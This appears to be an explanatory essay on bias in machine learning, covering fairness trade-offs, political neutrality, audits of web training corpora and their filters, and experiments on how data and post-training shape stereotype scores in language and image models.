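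Chouldechova's formula shows that allowing small differences in PPV and FNR between two groups can narrow the gap in their false positive rates. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.82 and an FNR of 0.22 for the group with a base rate of 51%, and a PPV of 0.78 and an FNR of 0.18 for the group with a base rate of 39%. Its false positive rates are then about 18% and 15%, so none of the three measures differs by more than 4 points. If the base rates were 50% and 20%, the same PPVs and FNRs would leave the false positive rates about 11 points apart.

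Kleinberg and colleagues had proved that approximate fairness is possible only when the base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. Consistent with this proof, Bell and colleagues show that "approximately" can be loose enough to cover many real cases.

They also tested, on 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, whether one could select some percentage of the people and keep all three measures close across groups. Every percentage they tried worked for predicting employment in New York, with people divided by race. No percentage worked for a Ukrainian-language exam, where the predicted outcome applied to 4% of female students and 11% of male students. A solution was easier to find when base rates were near 50%, and generally harder to find when people were divided by both race and sex, because the differences between groups grew.

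But developers can achieve less than these tests suggest. The researchers' program used people's true outcomes to search for a suitable set, whereas a deployed model has to predict those outcomes. The experiments show that an approximately fair selection exists, but not whether a model could find it from the recorded features.

Dai and Xiao propose keeping conflicting measures and setting an acceptable range for each. They argue that dropping a measure also drops the moral view behind it. This is sensible advice for reporting results, but someone still has to set the ranges, and people who disagree about fairness will probably disagree about the ranges too.

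### Inductive bias is a different thing

Another argument that bias is unavoidable goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who argued in his 1980 paper *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* that no system can learn without bias. By "bias" he meant a preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 have the outputs 2, 4 and 6. The rule 2x fits these examples and predicts 8 for an input of 4. The rule 2x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits them just as well but predicts 14. To choose between the two, the learner needs a prior preference, such as one for straight lines. Researchers now call this preference inductive bias.

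Mitchell's argument is correct, but it does not follow that a model must be unfair to anyone. In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) separate inductive bias from historical and social bias and conclude that inductive bias may or may not affect how a model treats people. It can even make predictions more accurate. *How to Shift Bias* shows that a strong preference for one rule minimises statistical bias, the systematic error in a learner's guesses, if the rule is correct and maximises it if the rule is wrong.

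The two kinds of bias can be connected. Hellström and colleagues describe a loan system that approves applicants only if their estimated probability of repayment passes a threshold. Predictions are usually less certain for a group with few records, so more of its good applicants may fall short. This harm comes from the threshold and the shortage of data. A developer can change both, but the system would still need some inductive bias.

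*Why we need biased AI* (2022) conflates different senses of bias. It argues that learning systems need deliberate presets and tendencies, and cites Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem as proof that neutrality is unachievable. The theorem is about unequal error rates, and a system's need for presets is no evidence that those rates must be large.

### Political neutrality

A neutral target is especially hard to define for political views. A developer could balance a corpus between left and right, match it to voters' opinions, or weight sources by reliability, and each choice would favour somebody. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can fully achieve it. Their reasons are that a moderate answer is also a political position, that declining to take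 a side tends to help the stronger side, and that neutrality rests on values, such as tolerance, that not everyone shares.

Fisher and colleagues also argue on technical grounds that people with biases produce and select the training data, and a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer. This argument is less convincing as proof that neutrality is impossible, because it mostly describes current methods, and they call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research challenge.

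They follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they offer eight ways to approximate it. A model can refuse to answer, which is safe but unhelpful, or present every reasonable view, which is informative but long and may lend weak views undeserved credibility. It can also label its own slant, or give everyone the same answer regardless of the information it has about them. Developers can also offer several models with different leanings. They doubt that neutrality is always desirable, partly because equal treatment might require a model to include less reliable information.

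In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Hagendorff (2025) rejects neutrality as a goal. He argues that training a model to be harmless and honest must make it lean left, because those aims coincide with progressive principles. In his view, researchers who treat the lean as a defect are arguing against the training.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, propose a definition of a neutral answer. They first exclude any answer to a question if another would get more approval from one side without losing approval from the other. The neutral answer is the remaining one that the two sides approve of most equally. To test this definition, they asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, including abortion and gun control, and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

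The default answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 0.72 from the more liberal side of each issue and 0.60 from the more conservative side. When the researchers told the same model to write one short paragraph for each side, the scores were 0.69 and 0.68. These balanced answers came closest to the definition on 60% of the issues, and on every issue some answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. On average, participants' approval was less than 10% lower than for an answer that simply took their side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion.

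The experiment makes Hagendorff's "inevitable" look too strong, at least for approval, since a change of instructions nearly closed the gap. But it doesn't test his claim directly, because that claim is about the values that training instils. It also doesn't refute Fisher and colleagues, because Stray and colleagues still had to decide that both sides count equally however many people hold each view, that each issue has two sides, and that approval is what matters. They accept that approval is not the same as truth, and they chose questions about values over questions of fact. Their target is not free of values, but it is precise enough to measure a model against.

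Different definitions of neutrality may also produce more similar judgments than their wording suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to rate the neutrality of encyclopedia articles by a written definition based on Wikipedia's own rule. When it repeated the ratings for 100 pairs of articles without the definition, 86% of the ratings stayed exactly the same and about 4% switched between positive and negative. The models may have used a similar idea of neutrality learned in training, so the result does not show that people with different politics would agree.

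### Measuring error against a stated target

People may always disagree about the right target, but a developer can still measure and reduce the error against a stated one. Even someone who dislikes a target of 15% women can check that 50 women in 1,000 photographs is 10 percentage points below it. The same approach works for opinions. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research that compares the spread of a model's answers to survey questions with that of a chosen human population. As Stray and colleagues point out, nobody argues that such a population's opinions are neutral. A developer can still try to reduce the measured difference between the model's answers and the population's.

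The first step is often the same whichever target is chosen. In the engineer example, raising the share of women from 5% to 15% moves the dataset closer to all three targets, which conflict only above 15%. Similarly, a more accurate risk-scoring tool can make fewer errors of both kinds in every group. Bell and colleagues found that higher accuracy also leaves more room for approximate fairness.

Beyond that point, the developer has to choose a target and defend it. A court can decline to use a risk score if it finds every available pattern of errors unacceptable, but its judges will still have to estimate who is dangerous. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues also applies to the judges' estimates if those are imperfect and the base rates differ between groups.

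## What audits of web text and image collections find

A web page becomes training data only if someone publishes it, a crawler (a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds) reaches it, the site lets the crawler in, and the developer's filters keep it. Some pages are more likely than others to get through each stage, so each stage can add selection bias. Audits of public corpora have measured how much bias these stages add, though more reliably for some than for others.

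### Who publishes

English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0% and German at 5.9%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). This measure counts every website equally, whatever its size. In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found that English was the main language of 50.5% of the million most visited sites. Their list is based on visits by Chrome users, so it undercounts Chinese, because Chrome is not widely used in mainland China. Keenable counted 122 languages that each had less than 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl, in *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*.

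English-language sites are a narrow group. For *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues collected 10.3 million English-language sites with an "about" page and used those pages to work out who ran each site. About three-quarters belonged to organisations. Of the sites whose country the researchers could identify, most were linked to the United States or the United Kingdom.

Even a perfect copy of the web would be a poor sample of the world's people. Whether that is a fault depends on the dataset's intended use. A search engine needs data that reflects the web as it is, while a chatbot for the general public needs data that better represents the people who will use it.

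### Which pages the crawler reaches

Most developers who describe their data rely on Common Crawl. It supplied more than 80% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. For *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) interviewed Common Crawl's director and main crawl engineer in 2023 to find out how the organisation chooses pages.

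Since 2017, the choice has depended mainly on a measure called harmonic centrality, which ranks a domain (such as wikipedia.org) by how closely other domains link to it:

score of a domain = the sum of 1/d over all other domains

Here d is the number of links on the shortest path from the other domain. Suppose 100 domains link directly to a newspaper and 1,000 more are two links away. If we ignore more distant domains, the newspaper scores 100 + 1,000/2 = 600. A village club with two direct links and ten domains two links away scores 2 + 10/2 = 7. The crawler is more likely to visit a domain with a higher score, and it saves more of that domain's pages. It also raises the priority of new addresses and those it has not visited for a while.

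The ranking is meant to keep out spam. In August 2023, Common Crawl's database held 25 billion addresses, and each monthly crawl stopped at about three billion. The director told Baack that a crawl ten times larger would reach lower-ranked pages and bring in "more junk". Crawls are still a similar size, as the April 2026 index on Hugging Face, a company that hosts datasets and models, has 2.19 billion rows. The ranking disadvantages sites that few others link to, which Baack expects to include those of digitally marginalised communities. Further crawls do little to help these sites, because about half of each month's addresses have appeared in an earlier crawl and the same ranking guides the choice of the rest. Collecting more data in this way keeps the skew, as Meng's identity would predict.

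Facebook and other large social media platforms have long blocked Common Crawl, so much everyday conversation is missing from it. Its crawler also runs on computers in the United States, and sites with several language versions tend to send it the English one. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of all websites and 33.7% of the million most visited are multilingual. The crawl could therefore be missing a lot of text in other languages, though Baack does not measure how much.

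Common Crawl's staff reject the idea that their archive is a copy of the internet. One engineer called it "reasonably representative" but said it holds a very small part of the web, whose full size nobody knows. *Q2 2026 Update* (Skrenta, June 2026), written on the organisation's behalf, states that the dataset "should be representative of the open web" and describes work on neglected languages. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found some support for the engineer's view when they drew a billion tokens at random from a 2025 crawl. The mix of languages and subjects resembled that of the million most visited sites, apart from less adult material and more German. But a link-based ranking should capture popular sites best, so the comparison doesn't test how well the crawl covers obscure ones.

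### Which sites refuse

A site can use a robots.txt file to specify which crawlers may fetch its pages, but compliance is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file, while *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) cites an experiment in which compliance varied by type of crawler.

Websites' refusals to be crawled rose quickly once AI companies began to name their crawlers in 2023. *terms.txt* (2026) summarises an audit by Longpre and colleagues of 14,000 domains that feed three public corpora. Between April 2023 and April 2024, the share of the corpora's tokens that robots.txt restricted for AI crawlers rose from almost zero to more than 5%, and to more than a quarter for the most actively maintained domains. Sites' terms of service restricted far more, 45% of one corpus, and often contradicted the same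 site's robots.txt. Two developers who say they respect publishers' wishes could therefore end up with very different corpora, depending on which they follow.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that in August and September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited sites and 25.2% of the top thousand completely blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Of the million, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The studies reviewed in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* find that blocking surged early and then grew more slowly, so these rates may still be roughly right.

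Sites that block AI crawlers differ from those that don't, which skews a corpus. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked 3,668 news outlets against ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that grades accuracy and political slant. Of the outlets rated high for accuracy, 55.4% blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. Grouped by slant, 58.0% of neutral outlets blocked it, as did 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found a similar gap. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of reputable news sites completely blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites.

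The effect of blocking on training corpora is less clear. FineWeb is a large English corpus that Hugging Face filters from Common Crawl. Between its 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of its tokens from highly accurate outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the share from domains with strongly partisan audiences rose from 27.7% to 31.0%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise, and their paper gives much larger increases in its discussion than in its results. The comparison also starts three years before most of the blocking. The feared decline in educational content did not appear, as the share of FineWeb that scores well for educational value rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

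Developers can still get text from sites that block their crawlers. Old crawls contain pages from before the blocks, though this text gets older every year. In FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, more than 20% of the tokens from crawls before 2024 came from pages that their domains now bar Common Crawl from collecting. Companies can also pay for access. *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *Le Monde* admit OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements while blocking others. Public corpora may lose the most, since publishers cannot use robots.txt to bar training while allowing other uses, and *terms.txt* reports that publishers trying to stop commercial training often block archives and researchers too.

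### Where the pages come from

Web pages rarely record where their authors live, so researchers have to infer which regions a corpus covers. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) did this for FineWeb and its non-English companion, FineWeb-2. They could assign a region to 25.61% of the 30.9 billion documents in the two collections.

Their program reads only the page's address. It tries several clues in a fixed order and stops at the first that points to a country:

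1. An explicit setting in the address, such as "gl=US".
2. A match in a table of 1.3 million known address patterns. The program looks for the site and first folder (pwc.com/uk), then the full site name, then the domain.
3. A country code elsewhere in the address, as in uk.airbnb.com.
4. A country ending, such as .fr or .jp. The program ignores endings that people often use for other reasons, such as .ai and .tv.

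The table is based on Common Crawl records from 2008 to 2026. Each record counts as a vote for a country. The vote has a weight of 3 if the country ending in the web address agrees with both the language code in the page and the one the server sends, and less if the clues are missing or conflict. A pattern is labeled "high" confidence when one country has at least 20 weighted votes, at least 90% of the total, and support from three or more crawls.

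Addresses without a country ending are the main obstacle to placing pages by region. In one 2025 crawl, Common Crawl counted 55.38% of addresses under generic endings such as .com, which give no region. English pages are the hardest to place. Al Ghussin and colleagues found a region for 54.63% of documents in a small sample of FineWeb's English documents, but for only 25.61% of the full set. The documents with a region are not a random sample of the whole. Their largest group is English from the United Kingdom, at 1.33 billion documents, even though Lucy and colleagues found more English-language sites in the United States. A likely reason is that American sites mostly use .com.

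To check the labels, the researchers took 1,000 addresses at each level of confidence and compared the label with the country of the server and with the region declared in the page's code:

| Confidence in the label | Matches declared region | Matches server | All three differ | All three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 41% | 22% | 14% | 9% |
| Medium | 16% | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| Low | 10% | 17% | 23% | 4% |
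| Clues 3 and 4 only | 17% | 38% | 33% | 9% |

Even the highest-confidence labels match the page's own declaration less than half the time. This leaves little evidence that the labels are right, though it does not prove them wrong, because the signals measure different things. For example, an Egyptian recipe in Arabic may be hosted on a French server under a .com address. Al Ghussin and colleagues advise against using the labels to say where an author lives.

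The labels are still good enough to show very large differences. The amount of text varies more than a hundredfold between regions, and labelling errors are unlikely to produce a gap that large. A twofold difference between two countries would be much less trustworthy. The range is even wider for individual languages, with 546 documents in Chichewa from Malawi and 1.33 billion in British English.

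A large document count can also overstate how much a region's people have written. In the Caribbean, the corpus has 66.5 million English documents but only 3.6 million in the region's other main languages. Of the nearly 6,000 language-region combinations that the researchers studied in detail, 34% got more than half of their documents from a single domain. In 83 combinations, every document came from one domain, typically a multilingual portal or a site full of machine-translated pages.

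An audit can have sampling problems of its own. An earlier version of the analysis seemed to show that the corpus had almost nothing on Caribbean culture. The researchers had included all the non-English text but only about 2% of the English text, and Caribbean pages are mostly in English. The gap disappeared when they used the full data.

### How filters treat African American Language

Filtering is the stage that developers control. When Google built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl, it dropped, among other things, every page that contained a word from a public list of obscenities. The list was mainly aimed at pornography, but an audit by Dodge and colleagues (2021), cited by Baack and others, found that it also removed harmless pages by and about gay and transgender people.

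*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American Language remains in 12 public corpora. Many Black Americans use this variety of English, which has its own grammar. For example, "he be driving" means that he habitually drives. The researchers ran a classifier over each corpus and counted the documents for which African American Language was the most likely label. These made up 0.18% of RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which is heavily filtered.

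That is a 200-fold difference, but the two corpora differ in more than their filters. It is fairer to compare FineWeb-Edu with FineWeb, because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of it. FineWeb's share is about 0.03%, so choosing pages for educational value cut the share to roughly a thirtieth. C4 can similarly be compared with a version made without the word list. The list removed about 8% of all documents and 37% of those labelled as African American Language.

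These shares depend on a classifier that is often wrong. Its makers developed it on Twitter posts, and Deas and colleagues had three native speakers with training in linguistics check its work on texts from C4. Their verdicts got worse as the classifier became more confident:

| Probability given by the classifier | C4 documents | Share the annotators accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
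| 0.6 to 0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Above 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The annotators rejected about 58% of the texts when each row is weighted by its number of documents. Many of the rejected texts were lists of search terms or names of musicians. The true shares could therefore be less than half those reported, although the classifier must also miss some genuine examples, which nobody has counted.

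The text that remained often poorly reflected how people speak. The annotators thought 51% of the C4 texts they accepted were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by humans, and others were social media posts in which companies imitated the style. Depending on the version of C4, between 12% and 15% of the documents that the classifier picked out shared long runs of words with hip hop lyrics. The annotators also judged about a quarter of the texts in filtered C4 to reinforce stereotypes, but that figure is unreliable because they agreed with one another no more than they would have by chance.

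The researchers then tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity or quality. They used texts from RedPajama-v2 that the classifier had labelled, with a probability of at least 0.8, as either African American Language or the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. This evidence is limited because annotators had rejected about 70% of the C4 texts in that range of probability, so some filters may have been reacting to lists of search terms. A second test used transcribed conversations, tweets and lyrics from known sources, and 11 of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations. That test did not include other varieties of English, so it can't show whether the filters favour one variety over another. Deas and colleagues suspect that the choice of sources matters more than the filters,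 since transcripts of natural speech are rare online.

The right share is also hard to determine. Deas and colleagues compare their figures with the makeup of the US population, but not every Black American uses the variety, and people who speak it may write differently. Still, 0.0009% is below any plausible target, and a developer of a medical or legal assistant for Americans has good reason to look for more text in the variety.

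### What counts as high quality

Many filters score a page by its resemblance to text that the developer considers good. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to tell ordinary web pages from a mixture of Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had recommended. According to Lucy and colleagues, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) rebuilt this filter and applied it to high-school newspapers. Newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Because the texts were all of one kind, the result is harder to attribute to differences in genre.

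Lucy and colleagues extended the idea to ten filters and a collection of 10.3 million websites. They found that quality classifiers partly filter by subject matter. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages under a rebuilt GPT-3 filter retained 37% of the pages by game developers. Dropping only the bottom tenth removed 33% of those by home inspectors. Game developers' pages are more like what people share on Reddit than home inspectors' pages are, though they may be no better written.

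CLD2, a widely used program for identifying English, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed another test for English. Some of the removed pages contained product and place names that CLD2 misclassified as a foreign language, and others gave the same text in two languages. Topic explains part of the gap, since nearly 30% of the Eastern Asian sites were about industrial products and equipment, which filters tend to score low. But Asian pages still had the lowest English scores of any continent after adjustment for topic and length.

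Pages by individuals survived filtering more often than pages by organisations. One set of rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. The researchers had expected the opposite, because organisations can afford editors. They also found no significant link between a country's wealth and its scores. Filters do not always favour the powerful, so a developer has to measure a filter's skew and cannot predict it from general ideas about privilege.

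### Filters for images

Captions on web pages often have little to do with the pictures they accompany, so builders of image collections usually filter the pairs with CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts an image and a text into lists of numbers and scores how similar they are. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied this filter in *Who's in and who's out?*, using 12.8 million image-caption pairs from DataComp, a public project for comparing filtering methods. Like DataComp's designers, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

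English captions made up 35.5% of a random sample and passed the filter 48% of the time, which implies that their share rose to about 57%. In some 11,000 single-face images classified by Amazon's face-analysis software, there were 42% more male faces than female ones before filtering and 64% more afterwards. Representation bias, here the male share minus one half, rose from about 0.09 to 0.12. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms.

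Hong and colleagues call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that start with little data lose the largest share of it. It fits their results for language and gender but not for race. They estimate that about two-thirds of the faces were white, yet images of Black and Latino people passed more often. Software estimated all the group labels, and it makes more mistakes for some groups than for others. The study also does not establish why the pass rates differ. Some groups' images may come from sites with more careful captions.

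Filters can also let through material they should catch. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images that its makers also filtered with CLIP, went offline in December 2023 after the researcher David Thiel found thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it. Earlier audits of LAION collections by Birhane and colleagues had found racial slurs and other hateful content. DataComp removes sexual material before it applies CLIP, but Hong and colleagues still traced about 1% of a sample to websites in categories such as pornography and violence. CLIP measures only whether a caption fits a picture, so an abusive picture with an accurate caption can pass.

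### Open corpora and closed ones

Researchers can audit only the corpora that developers publish. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data of GPT-4o or Llama 3, and Baack notes that leading companies increasingly withhold such details for competitive reasons. Several of these companies run their own crawlers, and some buy licences, so their corpora may contain more news or conversation than the public ones and may be filtered better or worse. Public corpora are still good evidence about the many models trained on them, and Deas and colleagues included some public corpora that imitate commercial datasets.

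An audit of this kind measures what is in a corpus, not what a model learns from it. Halving a group's share of the text might greatly harm the model's performance for that group or barely affect it, and the only way to find out is to train models on both versions. Most of these studies also test each filter separately, while developers apply several in a row. If two filters remove the same pages, the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

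### Collecting only what can be documented

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is the best-known argument against building corpora this way. It holds that size does not guarantee diversity, because access to the internet is unequal, harassment drives some people off online platforms, and crawls and filters then favour those who remain and are already well represented. The paper proposes that developers budget for documentation and collect only as much data as they can document thoroughly within that budget.

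Later audits mostly support the claim about diversity. FineWeb has over a hundred times as many documents as C4, but a smaller share of them are in African American Language. It still has more than ten million such documents by the classifier's count, compared with about 280,000 in C4. The number of examples can matter more for prediction than the share, so a bigger corpus may help a group even as its share falls, though it helps less if the extra examples are song lyrics and advertising.

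The proposal on documentation is much less practical for a general-purpose model than for one with a narrow use. Baack reports that most developers consider hand-picked sources too small and too uniform to give the performance they want. A corpus can be documented after collection, as Al Ghussin and colleagues did with 30.9 billion documents, but their labels give no region for three-quarters of them. A hospital that trains a model on its own X-rays can record where every image came from, but the developer of a chatbot would have to give up most of the web to do the same.

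## What happens to bias when the training data is changed

To find out how the contents of a corpus affect a model's bias, researchers train two models that differ only in their data and test both. The results also vary by chance, because a number called the seed determines the model's random starting values and the random order in which it sees its examples. Training several models on the same data with different seeds shows how large this variation is. If a change to the data also makes the corpus larger or smaller, the researchers need a control model trained on a corpus that was enlarged or reduced at random by the same amount.

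These experiments take a lot of computing, since each comparison requires at least one more full training run. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) estimate that training BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models.

### How the stereotype benchmarks work

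The largest of these studies on language models, by Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, measured bias with two benchmarks (standard tests), CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Both contain sentences in two versions, one that fits a stereotype and one that goes against it. An example is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". A language model gives every sentence a probability, so the researchers can count how often it finds the stereotype likelier:

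stereotype score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotype is likelier)/(all pairs)

A score of 100 means the model always prefers the stereotype, and 50 means it has no overall preference. StereoSet also includes a third, unrelated version of each sentence to check that the model understands the text. In one item, the sentence says girls "tend to be more" soft (the stereotype), determined (the anti-stereotype) or fish (the unrelated option) than boys.

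The stereotype score doesn't measure how strong a preference is. A model that assigns "lazy" a slightly higher probability than "diligent" gets the same score as one that assigns it a probability a hundred times higher. A score of 50 could also come from a model with strong stereotypes about some groups and equally strong reverse stereotypes about others. And a model might assign "lazy" a higher probability only because it is the more common word.

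Many of the test items are also poor. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that crowd workers accepted 80% of a sample of its items as valid, compared with 62% for StereoSet. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2025) describes considerable noise in both benchmarks, citing an earlier audit by Blodgett and colleagues. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) mentions complaints about StereoSet's spelling and grammar, and about "stereotypes" that may be harmless or ambiguous. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) adds that CrowS-Pairs is about American stereotypes and that its short, isolated sentences miss bias that depends on context.

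A better score on a bias benchmark does not guarantee that a system will treat people more fairly. Trhlik and colleagues cite research that found only a limited correlation between scores on such benchmarks and bias in practical tasks. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing two models on the same sentences than for judging how much harm either would do.

### When a model acquires stereotypes

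Yahia and colleagues tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Most came from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. The OLMo 2 models had 1, 7 or 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model adjusts during training), and the Pythia models had 410 million or 1 billion.

In all of these models, the stereotype score rose steeply early in pretraining and then levelled off. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the steep rise happened within the first 130,000 training steps, about 6.8% of pretraining, while the model was also learning basic language skills. Yahia and colleagues suggest that the two happen together because the model learns a stereotype as it learns any other pattern of words that often occur together.

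They tested this explanation by counting words in samples of the pretraining text. Their measure, pointwise mutual information, compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

PMI = log [P(both words)/(P(first word) × P(second word))]

If "Italy" and "lazy" each appear in one passage in a thousand, they would appear together by chance in one passage in a million. If they appear together in four passages in a million, their PMI is log 4. For each test item, the researchers compared the PMI of the stereotyped wording with that of the opposite wording. The more the corpus favoured the stereotyped wording, the more strongly the model tended to prefer it, even after adjustment for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation was absent before training and consistently positive from training step 2,000 onwards. This is good evidence that the models learned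 the stereotypes from their training text, though a correlation cannot show how much a given change to the text would help.

### What a different recipe changes

To study how training data affects bias, Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models of 1 billion parameters each. The DataDecide project had trained the models identically but on different data. Some datasets used a different corpus, some left out one source, some applied a stricter filter, and some mixed two corpora in various proportions. The 25 models had largely similar bias profiles, and the differences between them followed no simple rule.

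Removing text from the forum Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50 on both benchmarks, but raised the race score on one and lowered it on the other. Removing FLAN, a collection of worked tasks and instructions, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for physical appearance. A quality filter that kept only the top tenth of documents raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 for another.

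Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Yahia and colleagues also tested 10 Pythia models trained on the same data with different seeds. The overall scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, so two models with identical data could easily differ by one or two points. The 3.7-point rise after filtering is outside that range, but the 1.85-point fall is within it.

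The mixtures of two corpora, Dolma 1.7 and DCLM-Baseline, show the same problem:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60.97 |
| 25% | 61.82 |
| 50% | 61.40 |
| 75% | 63.49 |
| 100% | 61.92 |

The highest and lowest scores are 2.5 points apart. The scores of five models trained on the same data would typically span about 2 points if they varied as much as the Pythia models' scores did. The Pythia models are smaller than the DataDecide ones, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that a 75% mixture is especially bad.

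Scores for single types of bias are even less reliable. The physical appearance score varied by 19.4 points across the 10 seeds, compared with 3.9 points for CrowS-Pairs as a whole. Some types have fewer than 100 test items, so a different result on one item moves the score by more than a point. Yahia and colleagues advise against relying on training several models and keeping the one with the best score, because the best seed on one benchmark was not the best on the other.

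### What post-training changes

Post-training changed the stereotype scores only slightly. The researchers also measured how strong each preference was by averaging the difference between the log probabilities of the two versions of a sentence. For stereotypes about professions, post-training strengthened the preference by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and 9.7% in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 but weakened it by 8.9% in Meta's Llama 3.2. For stereotypes about race, the preference weakened slightly in all three models.

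Yahia and colleagues then looked for the parts of each model that produce the preference. They fed in a sentence and added random noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the preference. Next they restored the model's original internal state at one point at a time and measured how much of the preference came back:

share restored = (preference after restoring − preference with noise)/(original preference − preference with noise)

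A value of 1 means that restoring the point brings back the whole preference, and 0 means that it brings back none of it. The same points mattered before and after post-training. The researchers could also insert an internal state from the model before post-training into the model after post-training, or the reverse, with nearly the same effect. Post-training seems to leave the underlying associations in place.

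A chatbot may still answer differently after post-training. The benchmarks measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, while post-training mostly shapes what it writes in reply to a user. A model can associate "Italy" with "lazy" without calling Italians lazy in its replies. Yahia and colleagues considered a question-answering benchmark, but many early checkpoints could not produce valid answers. They conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining. Their results are consistent with that conclusion but do not prove it, because the study compared ordinary recipes and post-training, not methods designed to reduce bias.

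### Balancing images and captions

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained over 150 CLIP-type image-text models, each on a billion image-caption pairs, to see how the two biases they had defined pass from the data to the model. They trained some models on the original data and others on data changed to reduce bias, in which men and women were equally common and no listed occupation was more common with one gender than with the other.

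Their method gives each image-caption pair a weight between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping the pair. It looks for weights that remove both biases while staying as equal as possible. Removing both is harder than removing one. In the example of the firm with 1,000 job applications, discarding 600 men's applications at random equalised the numbers of men and women but not their ratings. To equalise both, the firm would have to keep 200 men of whom managers had marked only 2 as fit for senior posts, the same number as among the 200 women.

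To measure representation bias, the researchers tested whether a model matched each of 8,000 varied photographs more closely with "man" or "woman". Few of the photographs show people, so a model should not favor either word. To measure association bias, they compared how closely the model matched the names of occupations with pictures of men and with pictures of women. Balancing the data reduced both biases, and the models could still tell men from women about as well as before.

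Indirect links are one reason balancing does not fully remove bias. Even if the data shows as many female pilots as male ones, a cockpit looks like a machine, and other images may link machines with men. The researchers therefore also tried removing the link between gender and a list of related objects, such as computers and briefcases. This reduced representation bias further but made association bias worse than simple balancing did, probably because the method could not meet so many conditions at once.

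They also tested whether balanced data can reduce bias when introduced late, by switching some models from the original data to the balanced data partway through training. Representation bias depended mostly on whichever data came last, even if it made up only the final 10% of training. Association bias depended on how much of the training used balanced data, whether it came first or last. A short period of balanced data at the end can therefore stop a model from preferring "man" by default, but will do much less to weaken its association between nurses and women. This fits the finding by Yahia and colleagues that post-training changes stereotypes little, since most of their test items are about associations.

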